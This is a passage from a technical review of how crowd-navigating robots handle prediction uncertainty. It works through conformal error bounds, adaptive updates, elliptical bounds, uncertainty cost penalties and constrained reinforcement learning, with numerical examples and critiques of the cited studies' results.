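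The counting depends on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and test cases could swap places without changing the probabilities. This holds for independent draws from one unchanging source but not for successive moments of one walk, where a large error at one moment usually means a large error at the next. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the usual remedy of scoring each recorded walk by its largest error, so that each walk counts as one case and the bound covers the whole path. A change in the people themselves is harder to deal with. For example, errors recorded on a campus at noon may be a poor guide to errors outside a bar at midnight.

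Even with exchangeable cases, 90% coverage is an average over everyone the robot meets. Suppose one pedestrian in twenty is running. A bound that covers 94.7% of the walkers and none of the runners still has 90% coverage overall. According to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), researchers have proved that coverage can't be guaranteed for each individual case under an arbitrary continuous distribution. An engineer can calibrate for runners separately, but only if the robot can recognise them and the recordings contain enough of them.

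Like any score based on prediction errors, the bound combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. A 90% circle for a pedestrian at a fork must cover both branches because she could take either one. A man on a scooter may get an equally large circle because the model has seen few scooters.

### Updating the bound while driving

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, dropped the assumption of exchangeability. Their method starts with a working miss rate equal to the target and adjusts it after every forecast. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers the working rate from 10% to 9.55%, and a hit raises it to 10.05%. The method then uses recent errors to set the bound for that rate. A run of misses can push the working rate below zero, which makes the region infinite.

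Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, showed that this is a special case of a simpler procedure, quantile tracking, which moves the bound itself. Yao and colleagues use this direct form, with a separate bound for each pedestrian and for each of the five prediction steps:

new bound = old bound + step size × (miss − target miss rate)

Here "miss" is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 if it did not (a hit). With a target miss rate of 10%, a step size of 0.1 and a bound of 0.30 metres, a miss adds 0.1 × 0.9, which raises the bound to 0.39 metres. A hit subtracts 0.1 × 0.1, which lowers it to 0.29 metres. Nine hits therefore cancel one miss, so the bound has no net change when one forecast in ten misses.

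Now suppose the person starts to behave differently and the error jumps to 1.0 metre. The bound grows by 0.09 metres after each miss, to 0.39, then 0.48, and so on up to 1.02 metres, so eight forecasts in a row miss before it catches up. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (Li, Guo and Li, 2026), which follows the same simulation set-up, gives the time step as 0.25 seconds. The robot therefore plans with a circle that is too small for 2 seconds.

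A larger step size shortens the delay but makes the bound fluctuate more. The table shows the same calculation for the three step sizes that Yao and colleagues use. The last column applies if the error then falls back below 0.30 metres and stays there.

| Step size | Change after a miss | Change after a hit | Misses before the bound reaches 1.0 m | Time to return to 0.30 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
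| 0.05 | +0.045 m | −0.005 m | 16 (4 s) | 36 s |
| 0.1 | +0.09 m | −0.01 m | 8 (2 s) | 18 s |
| 0.2 | +0.18 m | −0.02 m | 4 (1 s) | 9 s |

*Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) describes the same trade-off for a related family of controllers. Aggressive settings restore coverage quickly but can make coverage and region size oscillate, while slow settings can leave the region too small for a long time. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set the step size to a tenth of the largest recent error, so the bound moves faster when errors are large.

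Yao and colleagues run three versions of the update in parallel, each with a different step size, and draw one at random each time, with probabilities that favour those that have recently performed best. The method comes from *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022). On the real robot, a person who had been walking in circles stopped, and the bound shrank almost to zero in about 3 seconds. At six updates a second, the bound from the fastest version could fall by 0.36 metres in that time.

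For a 90% bound, the standard loss adds 0.9 for each metre by which the bound is too small and 0.1 for each metre by which it is too large. Yao and colleagues print these weights reversed in the formula that scores the versions, which would favour versions with small bounds. This may be only a misprint, because the coverage they measured is on target, but the formula is worth checking before reuse.

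Their update also compares each new error with the latest bound instead of the bound issued with the forecast. For a five-step forecast, the robot acted on a bound four updates older than the one in the comparison. The update therefore controls a slightly different miss rate from that of the bounds the robot acted on. *CoCoNav* avoids this by storing each bound with its forecast and comparing the forecast's error with that bound.

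### Coverage over the long run

Yao and colleagues measured coverage of 90.21%, 91.53%, 92.34%, 90.78% and 90.55% for forecasts one to five steps ahead, against a target of 90%. They also found that the bounds are too small at first for a person who has just come into view. The initial bounds range from 0.1 metres for forecasts one step ahead to 0.5 metres for five, but the first errors are larger because the predictor has too little data on the person's movement to forecast accurately. The bounds adjust to these errors after several steps.

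This weakness at the start matters because a person who steps out from behind a parked van may be close to the robot when it first detects them. One remedy would be to set the starting values with split conformal prediction, using only the first few forecasts for each recorded pedestrian. The circles around new arrivals would then be large at first and shrink as the forecasts proved accurate. If the tracker loses someone and gives them a new identity, the bound would restart, so the starting values would matter partway through an encounter too.

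The 90% coverage is a long-run average and isn't guaranteed for the next step. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls this a weaker guarantee than the one possible with exchangeable data. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that, without assumptions about the data, guaranteeing coverage at every step would require infinitely large regions.

The worked example shows that a good average miss rate can hide a dangerous period. The bound rises from 0.30 to 1.02 metres over eight misses, then returns to 0.30 metres after 72 hits. The method therefore meets its target of missing 10% of forecasts (8 of 80), but all eight misses fall in the 2 seconds after the person changes behaviour.

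The average miss rate can also take longer to settle than an encounter lasts. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that after T updates the miss rate differs from the target by at most (b + η)/(ηT), where η is the step size and b is the largest possible error. With a step size of 0.1 and errors of at most 1 metre, the bound is 11/T. If a pedestrian is in view for 10 seconds, T is 40, so the theorem still allows a miss rate of 37.5%. Guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target takes 1,100 updates, or more than four and a half minutes with the same person.

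The guarantee holds because the bound always equals its starting value plus the step size times the surplus of misses over the target. As long as errors are limited, the bound cannot grow forever, so the surplus cannot either. This argument does not require the bound to fit the present situation. Gibbs and Candès discuss a criticism by Bastani and colleagues, who pointed out that a method can reach its target by alternating between regions that are too large and too small. For example, a method that gives an infinite region on nine steps out of ten and an empty one on the tenth would have exactly 90% coverage but be useless. An assessor should therefore ask for the size of the regions as well as the coverage, and for the coverage in the first seconds after a change in behaviour.

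A policy can also be bad even when the error bound is accurate. A pedestrian who ignores the robot and walks in a straight line is easy to predict, so her error bound may be small even as she walks into the robot's path. The bound measures the predictor's error, but the policy fails because its actions are safe only if she steps aside. This probably helps explain why error estimates did not protect the policies that Yao and colleagues trained among cooperative people.

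### When the robot changes how people walk

People react to a robot, so a bound calibrated under one way of driving can be wrong under another. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian deciding whether to cross in front of a car. Data recorded with a slow car are not exchangeable with data from an accelerating one. Recalibrating is circular because a new bound changes the car's plan, which changes how people walk, which then requires another bound. Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, call this an endogenous distribution shift because the robot's own caution causes it.

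The problem is most serious for bounds that engineers compute beforehand and leave fixed. The adaptive update's long-run guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on where the errors come from. But the robot learns about a new reaction only by mispredicting real people, and Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025) object in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* that this takes too long.

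One alternative is to simulate people's reactions before the robot moves. The robot first forecasts everyone's path and plans a route as if the forecasts were exact. A simulator then runs several short episodes in which people respond to that route, and the results are used to compute error bounds. The robot replans with those bounds, and the cycle repeats for a fixed number of rounds or until the plan and the bounds stop changing. A penalty on large changes to the plan keeps the bounds from swinging back and forth between rounds.

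Huang and colleagues tested the method with ten simulated people, who used ORCA to avoid one another and the robot. One baseline computed fixed bounds from simulations without a robot. Two adaptive baselines combined errors from several people, one by averaging them and the other by treating everyone's forecast as a miss if anyone's was. Each robot replanned after either five steps of its plan or one. "Arrivals" are runs out of 100 in which the robot reached its goal without a collision.

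| Method | Coverage, five steps | Arrivals, five steps | Coverage, one step | Arrivals, one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds | 85% | 99 | 82% | 100 |
| Adaptive, average person | 89% | 99 | 91% | 98 |
| Adaptive, worst person | 91% | 98 | 96% | 96 |
| Simulated reactions | 93% | 98 | 90% | 97 |

Coverage here means that all five predicted positions fell inside their circles. The target miss rate was 5% for each position, so the guarantee for all five together is only 75%, and every method exceeded that. The fixed bounds had the lowest coverage in both columns, which supports the claim that ignoring people's reactions makes bounds too small. The lower coverage did not lead to more collisions, however. The robot with fixed bounds arrived at least as often as any other, and 100 runs are too few to distinguish 97 arrivals from 100. The adaptive method that used the worst person had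 the highest coverage when the robot replanned at every step, but its larger circles lengthened the average trip to 12.95 seconds, compared with 11.33 for simulated reactions.

The coverage figures make the theoretical guarantee look stronger than it is. The guarantee applies only if the cycle converges and the planner finds a feasible route. The probability of avoiding everyone over the whole forecast is then at least 1 − αNT, where α is the miss rate for each position, N is the number of people and T is the number of steps. With a 5% miss rate, ten people and five steps, this bound is −1.5, so it guarantees nothing. A 90% guarantee for the same number of people and steps would require a miss rate of 0.2%, and split conformal prediction would then need at least 499 calibration errors per step.

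One round of simulation gave the same 93% coverage as ten. Huang and colleagues attribute this to using ORCA for both the simulated reactions and the test crowd, and expect real people to require more rounds. More rounds would not help if the simulator left out some kinds of pedestrians the robot would meet. Everyone in the calibration runs tries to avoid the robot, so the method would compute a bound suited to someone who steps aside, even for a man looking at his phone. A builder could make some of the simulated people ignore the robot, but would have to guess how many.

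Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues start with a bound large enough for any permitted plan, then run the plan repeatedly and compute a new bound from the errors they observe, without relying on a simulator. Before switching to a new plan, they add a margin for how people might respond to it. The margin is the largest change in the robot's commands multiplied by a constant that limits how far a person's path can shift in response. If the largest change is 0.1 metres per second and the constant is 2 metres for each metre per second, the margin is 0.2 metres. They prove that, under further conditions, the plan and the bound converge.

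This method addresses the circularity more directly than a fixed bound does, but the constant has to be known. A very small change in the robot's speed may lead a pedestrian to pass in front of it instead of behind it, which shifts the pedestrian's path by metres. The method also needs a lot of data. For a 10% miss rate with 95% confidence, the formula requires at least 150 runs with each version of the plan before it gives any bound.

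### Ellipses instead of circles

A circular error bound suits a predictor that is equally likely to be wrong in every direction. If the predictor mostly misjudges a person's speed, the errors lie along the direction of travel, and a circle large enough to cover them also takes up free space on both sides. Li and colleagues use ellipses that adapt to the direction of past errors.

Their method treats each error as an arrow from the predicted to the actual position. It adds up the squares and products of the arrows' components in a two-by-two matrix, which gives the direction in which errors are largest. It then rescales the matrix so that it describes only shape. An error that reaches a metres along the ellipse's long axis and c metres across it gets the score

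score = √(a²/λ₁ + c²/λ₂), with λ₁ × λ₂ = 1

The adaptive update from the worked example then runs on this score, and its result, q, sets the size of the ellipse. The ellipse extends q√λ₁ from its centre along the long axis and q√λ₂ along the short axis, and its area is πq². If q is 0.30 metres and the ellipse is twice as long as it is wide, it extends 0.42 metres along the long axis and 0.21 metres along the short axis. A circle with a radius of 0.42 metres would have twice the area.

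Li and colleagues compared the ellipses with Yao and colleagues' circles, using a target of 90%, in two crowds unlike those in training. In one, people crossed the robot's route at about 1.8 metres per second. In the other, people from both sides merged into a narrow stream.

| Crowd and steps ahead | Circles, average | Ellipses, average | Circles at step 40 | Ellipses at step 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
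| Crossing, 1 | 76.7% | 81.4% | 52.3% | 74.0% |
| Crossing, 2 | 73.0% | 79.1% | 67.8% | 78.3% |
| Merging, 1 | 82.9% | 87.1% | 59.5% | 68.1% |
| Merging, 2 | 85.3% | 87.9% | 62.3% | 71.0% |

The ellipses contained the pedestrian's actual position more often than the circles did and were 60% smaller, averaging 0.35 square metres against 0.89. Average coverage was still below the target for both. At step 40, 10 seconds into the episode, nearly half of the one-step circles in the crossing crowd missed the pedestrian. By step 80 their coverage had recovered to 91.4%, but their average area had doubled to 2.06 square metres.

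Part of the shortfall arises because Li and colleagues cap the radius at 1 metre so that the robot can still find a way through. They note that the 90% guarantee no longer applies once a bound reaches the cap. But the cap cannot account for all the misses. A circle at the cap has an area of 3.14 square metres, and the one-step circles in the crossing crowd averaged 1.07 square metres at step 40. At most about a third of them can have been at the cap, yet 48% missed. The other circles that missed were presumably still growing, like the bound in the worked example.

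The ellipse may do better partly because it expands to cover errors sooner. If it is already twice as long as it is wide, a 1-metre error along its length scores only 0.71, and a scale starting at 0.30 exceeds that after five misses instead of eight. But the ellipse takes time to develop this shape, because the matrix starts as a circle, with a weight equal to that of one imaginary 1-metre error in each direction. If a person's errors are all 0.3 metres and point the same way, it takes 34 of them, or 8.5 seconds, for the ellipse to become twice as long as it is wide.

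The drawback of the ellipse's narrow sides is that they can miss sideways errors. A 1-metre sideways error would score 1.41, above the cap, so the ellipse could not cover it until its shape changed. A pedestrian who has been walking steadily past the robot and suddenly turns towards it produces this kind of error. Li and colleagues' averages do not separate such turns from other errors, so a builder who prefers ellipses should measure their coverage for sudden turns before relying on the space they free up.

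## Penalising uncertain actions when the robot chooses

The earliest way to make a robot cautious when its network is uncertain uses model predictive control with a learned collision predictor. At every step, the robot scores each candidate movement by combining its predicted chance of collision, the uncertainty of that prediction and the movement's value for the task. It then starts the movement with the lowest score. This method doesn't need an error bound on anyone's path.

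Kahn and colleagues built their 2017 version to protect robots during training. A robot learning on real hardware has to hit things to find out which movements cause collisions, and fast collisions can wreck it. Their cost function is meant to keep collisions slow until the network has enough data.

### A collision cost that rises with speed

The cost of each candidate is

cost = task cost + P × w × speed²

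The task cost is the difference between the candidate's velocity and the target velocity, and the weight w sets how much a collision matters relative to the task. P is a risk-averse collision probability:

P = sigmoid(m + λs)

Here m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the networks' raw scores, and λ sets the amount of caution.

Suppose λ is 1 and the mean score is −4 in both a familiar corridor and an unfamiliar one. In the familiar corridor the standard deviation is 0.5, so P is 2.9%. In the unfamiliar corridor it is 3, so P is 26.9%. A controller that ignored the standard deviation would use 1.8% in both.

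Because the cost multiplies P by the squared speed, this difference makes the robot move more slowly in the unfamiliar corridor. If the target speed is 1.6 metres per second, w is 10 and P does not depend on the speed v, the cost is (1.6 − v) + 10Pv². This is lowest at v = 1/(20P), or at the target speed if that is lower. The robot therefore drives through the familiar corridor at the full 1.6 metres per second and slows to 0.19 metres per second in the unfamiliar one, without a separate rule for unfamiliar places.

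### Tests on drones and a model car

Kahn and colleagues tested the cost on three camera-equipped robots among fixed obstacles. Each run in the table is one complete training process.

| Robot | Target speed | Runs per setting | Effect of the uncertainty term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated drone | 0.5 m/s | 5 | Slower collisions; worse final performance if λ was too large |
| Real drone | 1.6 m/s | 5 | Fewer collisions, especially fast ones; slower progress towards the target speed |
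| Model car | 1.2 m/s | 2 | 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s; similar final performance |

The simulated drone had to get past a single cylinder and the real one past a single obstacle. A human pilot took over whenever the real drone was about to crash, and the algorithm counted each takeover as a collision. The car was allowed to crash at full speed. After training, it completed almost 70% of its drives without a collision, with or without the uncertainty term. With only two runs, the 13% difference could be due to chance. The collision counts also come from robots that were still learning, so they are weak evidence of how safe a fully trained robot would be.

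Kahn and colleagues tested in simulation whether the uncertainty term helped only by making the drone slower everywhere. They replaced λs with a constant, which adds the same amount to the score in familiar and unfamiliar places. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety and made the drone worse at its task. A constant of 100 made training much safer but greatly reduced task performance. The real uncertainty estimate gave a better trade-off between safety and task performance, so it must have contained some information about where to slow down.

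Adding the largest constant, 100, pushes the sigmoid to almost 1 for any plausible score, so every movement carries the full collision penalty and the drone flies slowly everywhere. Adding 10 would also bring the sigmoid close to 1 for any score above about −5. It did not improve safety, which suggests the networks often gave scores much lower than −5 to movements that ended in a collision. But the control is less decisive than it looks, because Kahn and colleagues tried no constant between 10 and 100, and one in that range might have done better than either.

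Raising the collision weight w without the uncertainty term did not reduce collisions. When a network wrongly predicts a collision probability near zero, a larger weight has little effect, because even ten times that probability is small.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the quality of the uncertainty estimate. If the estimate is too low, the robot may crash at full speed, and if it is too high, the robot never speeds up. They suggest that overestimated uncertainty is one possible reason why the real drone did not reach its best performance. *When World Models Lie* (2026) reports a similar problem with a robot arm. UNISafe, a safety method that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, had the lowest failure rate of the methods compared, but it intervened so often that the arm stalled and frequently left its task unfinished.

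### Steering around uncertain pedestrians

Lütjens and colleagues adapted the approach to pedestrians in 2018. Their robot compares 11 candidate movements, each defined by a heading, at this cost:

cost = 200 × variance + 25 × mean collision probability + 2 × seconds to goal

Suppose movement A passes close to the man on the scooter and takes 5 seconds to reach the goal. Its mean collision probability is 0.05, with a variance of 0.02. Movement B goes around him and takes 5.8 seconds, with a mean of 0.10 and a variance of 0.001.

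| Movement | Collision term | Time term | Cost without variance | Variance term | Full cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.25 | 10.0 | 11.25 | 4.0 | 15.25 |
| B | 2.50 | 11.6 | 14.10 | 0.2 | 14.30 |

Adding the variance term changes the robot's choice from A to B, even though the networks' average predicted probability of collision is twice as high for B. Choosing B is sensible only if the predictions for A, which have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, vary too much for their low average to be trusted.

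Lütjens and colleagues left speed out of the penalty because slowing down or stopping is not always safe. Their robot therefore responds to uncertainty by turning, which works only if some directions are more uncertain than others. A penalty that is equal for all 11 headings does not change the robot's choice. Kahn and colleagues' cost function would still favour slower movements when uncertainty is equal.

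A small preliminary test by Lütjens and colleagues showed that uncertainty can differ by direction. They trained networks only with obstacles on the robot's right and then placed one on its left. For headings towards this obstacle, the networks sometimes wrongly predicted no collision, but their predictions had high variance. A controller that penalises variance would choose a heading away from the obstacle.

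The main experiment used the same simulation as the variance measurements, with one robot, one cooperative pedestrian and four sensor faults. The baseline was the same system trained with a variance weight of zero. Lütjens and colleagues chart the collisions and describe the differences as follows.

| Condition | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| As in training | Similar |
| Noise on position and velocity | Fewer |
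| Velocity hidden | Fewer |
| Position hidden | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | Similar, but the baseline took longer to reach the goal |

Dropped observations raised the variance more than noise or a hidden velocity did, but they were the only fault for which the penalty did not reduce collisions. A larger rise in uncertainty therefore does not guarantee that the penalty will prevent more collisions. The penalty also cannot help when the variance stays low, as it did in these researchers' tests with pedestrians who would not step aside.

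### Why the penalty starts as a reward

During training, the variance weight starts at −50,000 rather than 200 and rises linearly, so for most of training the robot gets a reward for choosing uncertain movements.

Untrained networks give uninformative collision predictions, so the time term dominates and the robot drives straight at its goal. If an obstacle is in the way, the robot hits it repeatedly and never collects examples of going around it. A large negative weight on the variance makes the robot favour actions on which the networks disagree even slightly. At a weight of −50,000, a variance of 0.0001 lowers the cost by 5, the same reduction as saving 2.5 seconds of travel.

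Lütjens and colleagues tested the schedule with a fixed obstacle between the robot and its goal. When the obstacle was far from the starting point, a constant penalty and a rising one both led to almost no collisions. When it was close, the policy with the constant penalty got stuck, and 80% of its runs ended in a collision. The rising penalty led to a lower collision rate, averaged over five training sessions.

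If the weight rises linearly from −50,000 to 200, it is negative for 99.6% of the schedule. This is acceptable in a simulator, but it is the opposite of what Kahn and colleagues wanted, which was for real robots to avoid moving fast in uncertain places while learning. A builder who continues training on a real robot should not restart the schedule there.

### What the weights decide

The weights determine how much risk to pedestrians the robot accepts in return for speed. With weights of 25 for a certain collision and 2 for each second, a collision counts as much as 12.5 seconds of travel. If two movements have the same variance, the robot will accept up to 8 percentage points of extra predicted collision probability to arrive one second sooner. It can still turn away at a later step, so this is not the risk for the whole trip, but few operators would approve such a rule if it were explained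 to them in words.

The variance weight also determines how strongly the robot avoids uncertainty. Movements A and B tie at a weight of 150, so at 140 the robot would go past the scooter. It would do the same at a weight of 200 if the estimated variance were 30% lower. Because the variance from MC-dropout depends on the dropout rate, changing that rate without adjusting the weight changes how cautious the robot is.

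A weight of 200 can also make the robot choose a movement predicted to cause a certain collision over one with a much lower predicted risk. Suppose 20 of 100 predictions put one movement's chance of collision at 1 and the other 80 put it at 0. The mean is 0.2 and the variance 0.16, so the two terms add up to 37. If all 100 predictions put another movement's chance of collision at 1, the variance is 0 and the terms add up to only 25. The robot chooses this second movement if both take equally long. Lütjens and colleagues report no such case, but their cost function allows it.

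Keeping the variance weight at or below the collision weight prevents this. The variance of predictions with mean m cannot exceed m(1 − m), so with both weights at 25 the two terms never add up to more than 25. But this limit also weakens the penalty on uncertainty. In the choice between A and B, a variance weight of 25 would leave A with the lower total, 11.75 against 14.13. Kahn and colleagues' formula avoids the problem differently. P cannot exceed 1 however large the spread is, so an uncertain movement is never penalised more than a certain collision at the same speed.

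Capping the penalty can also hide differences in uncertainty. In *Task-Conditioned Uncertainty Costmaps for Legged Locomotion* (2026), a walking robot's planner multiplies the variance by an adjustable factor and caps the result at 100. Moderately and extremely uncertain ground get the same penalty if both reach the cap, and a larger factor brings more ground to it.

A builder can also stop travel time from outweighing safety. In *Motion Primitives-based Navigation Planning using Deep Collision Prediction* (Nguyen, Fyhn and colleagues, 2022), a drone first computes a collision cost for each candidate, equal to the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation. It discards every candidate whose cost exceeds the lowest by more than a set threshold, then picks the remaining candidate closest to the goal direction. In the choice above, the collision and variance terms total 5.25 for A and 2.70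 for B, so with a threshold of 2, the robot would discard A however much time it saved. However, the threshold is relative, so if every candidate is dangerous, the robot still executes one of the least dangerous.

*Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) describes a planner for use among pedestrians that combines weighted costs with fixed limits on collision probability and distance. An assessor can examine a limit such as "no closer than half a metre" directly, but the effect of a weight depends on all the other weights.

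### Evidence from later systems

Nguyen and colleagues' drone tests provide some of the clearest later evidence for this approach. In simulated scenes with familiar obstacles and accurate velocity estimates, neither their planner nor a version that ignored uncertainty collided in 20 flights. With unfamiliar obstacles and a forward-speed estimate that was wrong by 1 metre per second, the version that ignored uncertainty collided in all 20 flights and the full planner in 10. Because the full planner accounted for both model uncertainty and velocity errors, and the tests changed the obstacles and the velocity error together, the results do not show how much of the improvement came from penalising model uncertainty.

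*Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (Del Col, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a system derived from this one in real forests. An earlier version completed 5 of 15 flights through a dense stand of spruce, while the improved version completed all 15. The researchers had changed several components, so the gain can't be attributed to any one of them. They also added a separate check that blocks commands towards nearby obstacles, because the learned predictor still sometimes produced unsafe ones.

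Other researchers penalise uncertainty about what will happen next, rather than about whether a collision will happen. *World Models* (2026), a survey, describes MOPO, which lowers the reward for imagined steps on which an ensemble's predictions differ. In *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019) use an uncertainty penalty to train a driving policy from recorded motorway traffic, and credit Kahn and colleagues with a related cost. In tests where the other cars followed their recorded paths and did not react, the policy trained without the penalty never completed the road segment, while the policy trained with it succeeded in about 70% of attempts. The policy without the penalty had learned to choose actions whose predicted cost was low only because the prediction model was wrong about them.

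Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, found no such benefit for a simulated robot among eight fixed and four moving obstacles. The planner minimised the distance to the goal plus a weighted penalty. Wang tested four penalties for 200 episodes each, and the table shows the collision rates.

| Penalty based on | Weight 0 | Weight 1 | Weight 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement about the next state | 26% | 30% | 34% |
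| Learned collision predictor | 26% | 16% | 14% |
| Time to collision | 26% | 12% | 11% |
| Closest laser distance | 26% | 4% | 1% |

Disagreement was a poor guide to danger. Its correlation with closeness to an obstacle was only 0.108, and near moving obstacles it was −0.06, because their movement was predictable once the robot had seen them. The penalty therefore steered the robot towards predictable places, which were not necessarily safe. It could fail in the same way near a pedestrian who walks straight ahead and ignores the robot.

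The evidence that the penalty made the robot less safe is weaker than the evidence that it did not help. The rise from 26% to 34% over 200 episodes is less than two standard errors, assuming the two sets of episodes are independent. Wang reports a significance test against the learned collision predictor, but not against using no penalty.

The result also does not refute the approach of Kahn and Lütjens. Their networks predict collisions, and the uncertainty term modifies that prediction instead of replacing it. Wang did not test a learned collision predictor with its own uncertainty added. The test scenes also came from the same simulator settings as the training data, whereas an uncertainty penalty is meant for unfamiliar scenes.

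For any of these penalties, Wang recommends testing the signal before giving it any weight. The test measures how well the signal separates states that led to a collision from states that did not, using episodes kept out of training. Wang rejects any signal with an AUROC below 0.65. Disagreement about the next state scored 0.60 and the learned collision predictor scored 0.97. A robot that will work among people also needs this test on episodes with pedestrians who do not react to it, because a signal that passes with cooperative pedestrians can fail with these.

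Recent pedestrian planners apply the approach to forecasts of people's paths. In *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026), a robot crosses a Y-shaped corridor among 3 to 12 simulated people who follow ORCA and split between the two branches. The planner includes the uncertainty of each forecast in the cost of every candidate movement. Without calibration, which adjusts the stated uncertainty to match actual errors, the robot succeeded less often in dense crowds. *Socially Aware Robot Crowd Navigation via Online Uncertainty-Driven Risk Adaptation* (2025) discards predictions on which an ensemble of networks disagrees too much, instead of penalising them. The threshold for discarding predictions needs justification, as the weight of a penalty does.

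All of the planners that penalise uncertainty at run time need several candidate actions to compare, so they cannot work with a policy that outputs a single velocity. *SCOPE* (2024), which presents a method for predicting where moving obstacles will be, objects that the uncertainty estimates in Lütjens and colleagues' work and similar systems work within model predictive control, but engineers cannot add them directly to existing controllers or learned policies. *SCOPE* instead puts the predictions and their uncertainty into a costmap, a grid that gives each location a cost, which existing controllers and policies can use.

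## Training the policy to keep out of uncertain areas

A policy that outputs a single velocity has to learn during training how to respond to uncertainty. Engineers can include uncertainty in training as an input, a reward term or a constraint. An input adds the uncertainty estimate to the policy's observation and leaves the reward unchanged. A reward term penalises the robot for being where a person may soon be. A constraint measures such intrusions separately, and training maximises the reward while keeping them within a set limit, which is called constrained reinforcement learning. Systems with a reward term or a constraint usually supply the estimate as an input too, since a policy can respond only to what it observes.

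### How a cost limit changes the policy

Yao and colleagues use a constraint based on a cost, which their program calculates at every training step. The program places one circle around each pedestrian's present position and one around each of the positions predicted for the next two steps. The first circle's radius is the sum of the robot's radius, the person's radius and 0.25 metres. The other two circles use the current conformal error bound instead of the 0.25 metres. The cost of the step is 2.5 times the robot's deepest intrusion into any circle, in metres.

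Suppose the robot's radius is 0.2 metres, the person's is 0.4 and the error bound is 0.3. The circle around the predicted position then has a radius of 0.9 metres. If the robot's centre is 0.7 metres from that position, the intrusion is 0.2 metres and the cost is 0.5. With an error bound of 0.6 metres, the cost at the same position would be 1.25. The robot therefore incurs a higher cost near someone whose recent movements the predictor got wrong.

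The cost of an episode is the sum of the costs of its steps, and the limit applies to the average cost per episode. A limit of 0.4 allows an average total of 16 centimetres of intrusion per episode.

Training also needs a rule for trading reward against cost. The algorithm, PPO-Lagrangian, does this with a number called the Lagrange multiplier, λ. One network estimates the future reward from each situation and another estimates the future cost. For each action, the program calculates how far the outcome exceeded these estimates. The results are the reward advantage and the cost advantage, which it combines as

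combined advantage = (reward advantage − λ × cost advantage) / (1 + λ)

Training makes actions with a positive combined advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. The division keeps the updates from growing with λ.

Suppose the robot can cut between two people or go around them. Cutting through has a reward advantage of 0.5 and a cost advantage of 0.8, which means more cost than expected. Going around has a reward advantage of −0.1 and a cost advantage of −0.4. When λ is 0, the combined values are 0.5 and −0.1, so training favours cutting through. When λ is 1, they are −0.15 and 0.15, so training favours going around. The two options tie when λ is 0.5.

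After each batch of episodes, the program adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = old λ + learning rate × (average episode cost − cost limit)

With a limit of 0.4, an average cost of 1.4 and a learning rate of 0.05, λ grows by 0.05 per batch. If λ starts at 0 and the cost does not change, it reaches the tie at 0.5 after ten batches, after which training favours going around. Once the average cost drops below the limit, λ shrinks and the reward has more influence again.

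If λ settles at one value, the policy is roughly what a reward term with that weight would have produced. The constraint is useful because the engineer chooses an acceptable amount of intrusion and training finds the weight. In Yao and colleagues' runs, the average cost approached each limit they set.

A limit on collisions would give sparser feedback than a limit on intrusions. If 3% of episodes end in a collision, the other 97% would have no cost. Intrusions are more frequent and happen before a collision, when a different action could still prevent it.

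The multiplier is used only during training. The robot then runs only the finished policy. Nothing in this method checks the cost while the robot drives, so the average cost can exceed the limit in an unfamiliar crowd without any correction.

### Fewer collisions and longer trips

Yao and colleagues compared three versions of their system, all of which received the predicted paths. One had no uncertainty estimate, one received the estimate as an input, and the full system had both the input and the constraint. They trained the policies in their usual simulated crowd of twenty non-reacting people and tested them in four crowds. The table shows the collision rate and the average duration of successful trips.

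| Crowd | No uncertainty | Input only | Input and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.33%, 12.9 s | 5.92%, 13.4 s | 2.93%, 17.5 s |
| A fifth of people rushing | 25.81%, 13.3 s | 23.04%, 14.1 s | 12.75%, 18.3 s |
| People in groups | 28.93%, 14.9 s | 16.88%, 15.7 s | 5.71%, 20.2 s |
| Social force model | 4.32%, 12.4 s | 2.59%, 13.1 s | 1.04%, 18.2 s |

The full system had the lowest collision rate in every crowd. The benefit of the input alone is less certain. In the training crowd it lowered the rate by 1.4 percentage points, but the standard deviation across separately trained policies was 1.5 points without the input and 1.2 with it. The input appears to have helped much more with groups, but the study is inconsistent about which policy did poorly with them. The text attributes the poor result to the policy with the input, while the results table attributes it to the policy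 without. The figures above follow the table.

The full system does not depend on a sophisticated path predictor. With a predictor that assumes pedestrians keep their current velocity, it collided in 3.73% of episodes in the training crowd, 12.75% with rushing people and 5.41% with groups.

The constrained robot took 36% longer in the training crowd than the robot without uncertainty. In one episode that Yao and colleagues illustrate, an earlier learned policy heads straight for the goal and pedestrians gradually surround it, while the constrained policy leaves the crowd before approaching the goal. The detour adds distance, but the published path lengths are doubtful. The average path of 24.27 metres in 17.54 seconds implies a speed of about 1.4 metres per second, above the robot's stated maximum of 1.0. When Li and colleagues ran the same method, it covered 17.11 metres in 17.51 seconds,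 which is within the maximum.

To see how the cost limit affects behaviour, Yao and colleagues trained one policy at each of five limits and tested each policy for 1,250 episodes in the training crowd. The last column is the share of time steps in which the robot was somewhere a person's actual path would soon cross.

| Cost limit | Collision rate | Travel time | Time in people's paths |
|---|---|---|---|
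| 0.4 | 2.80% | 18.52 s | 2.73% |
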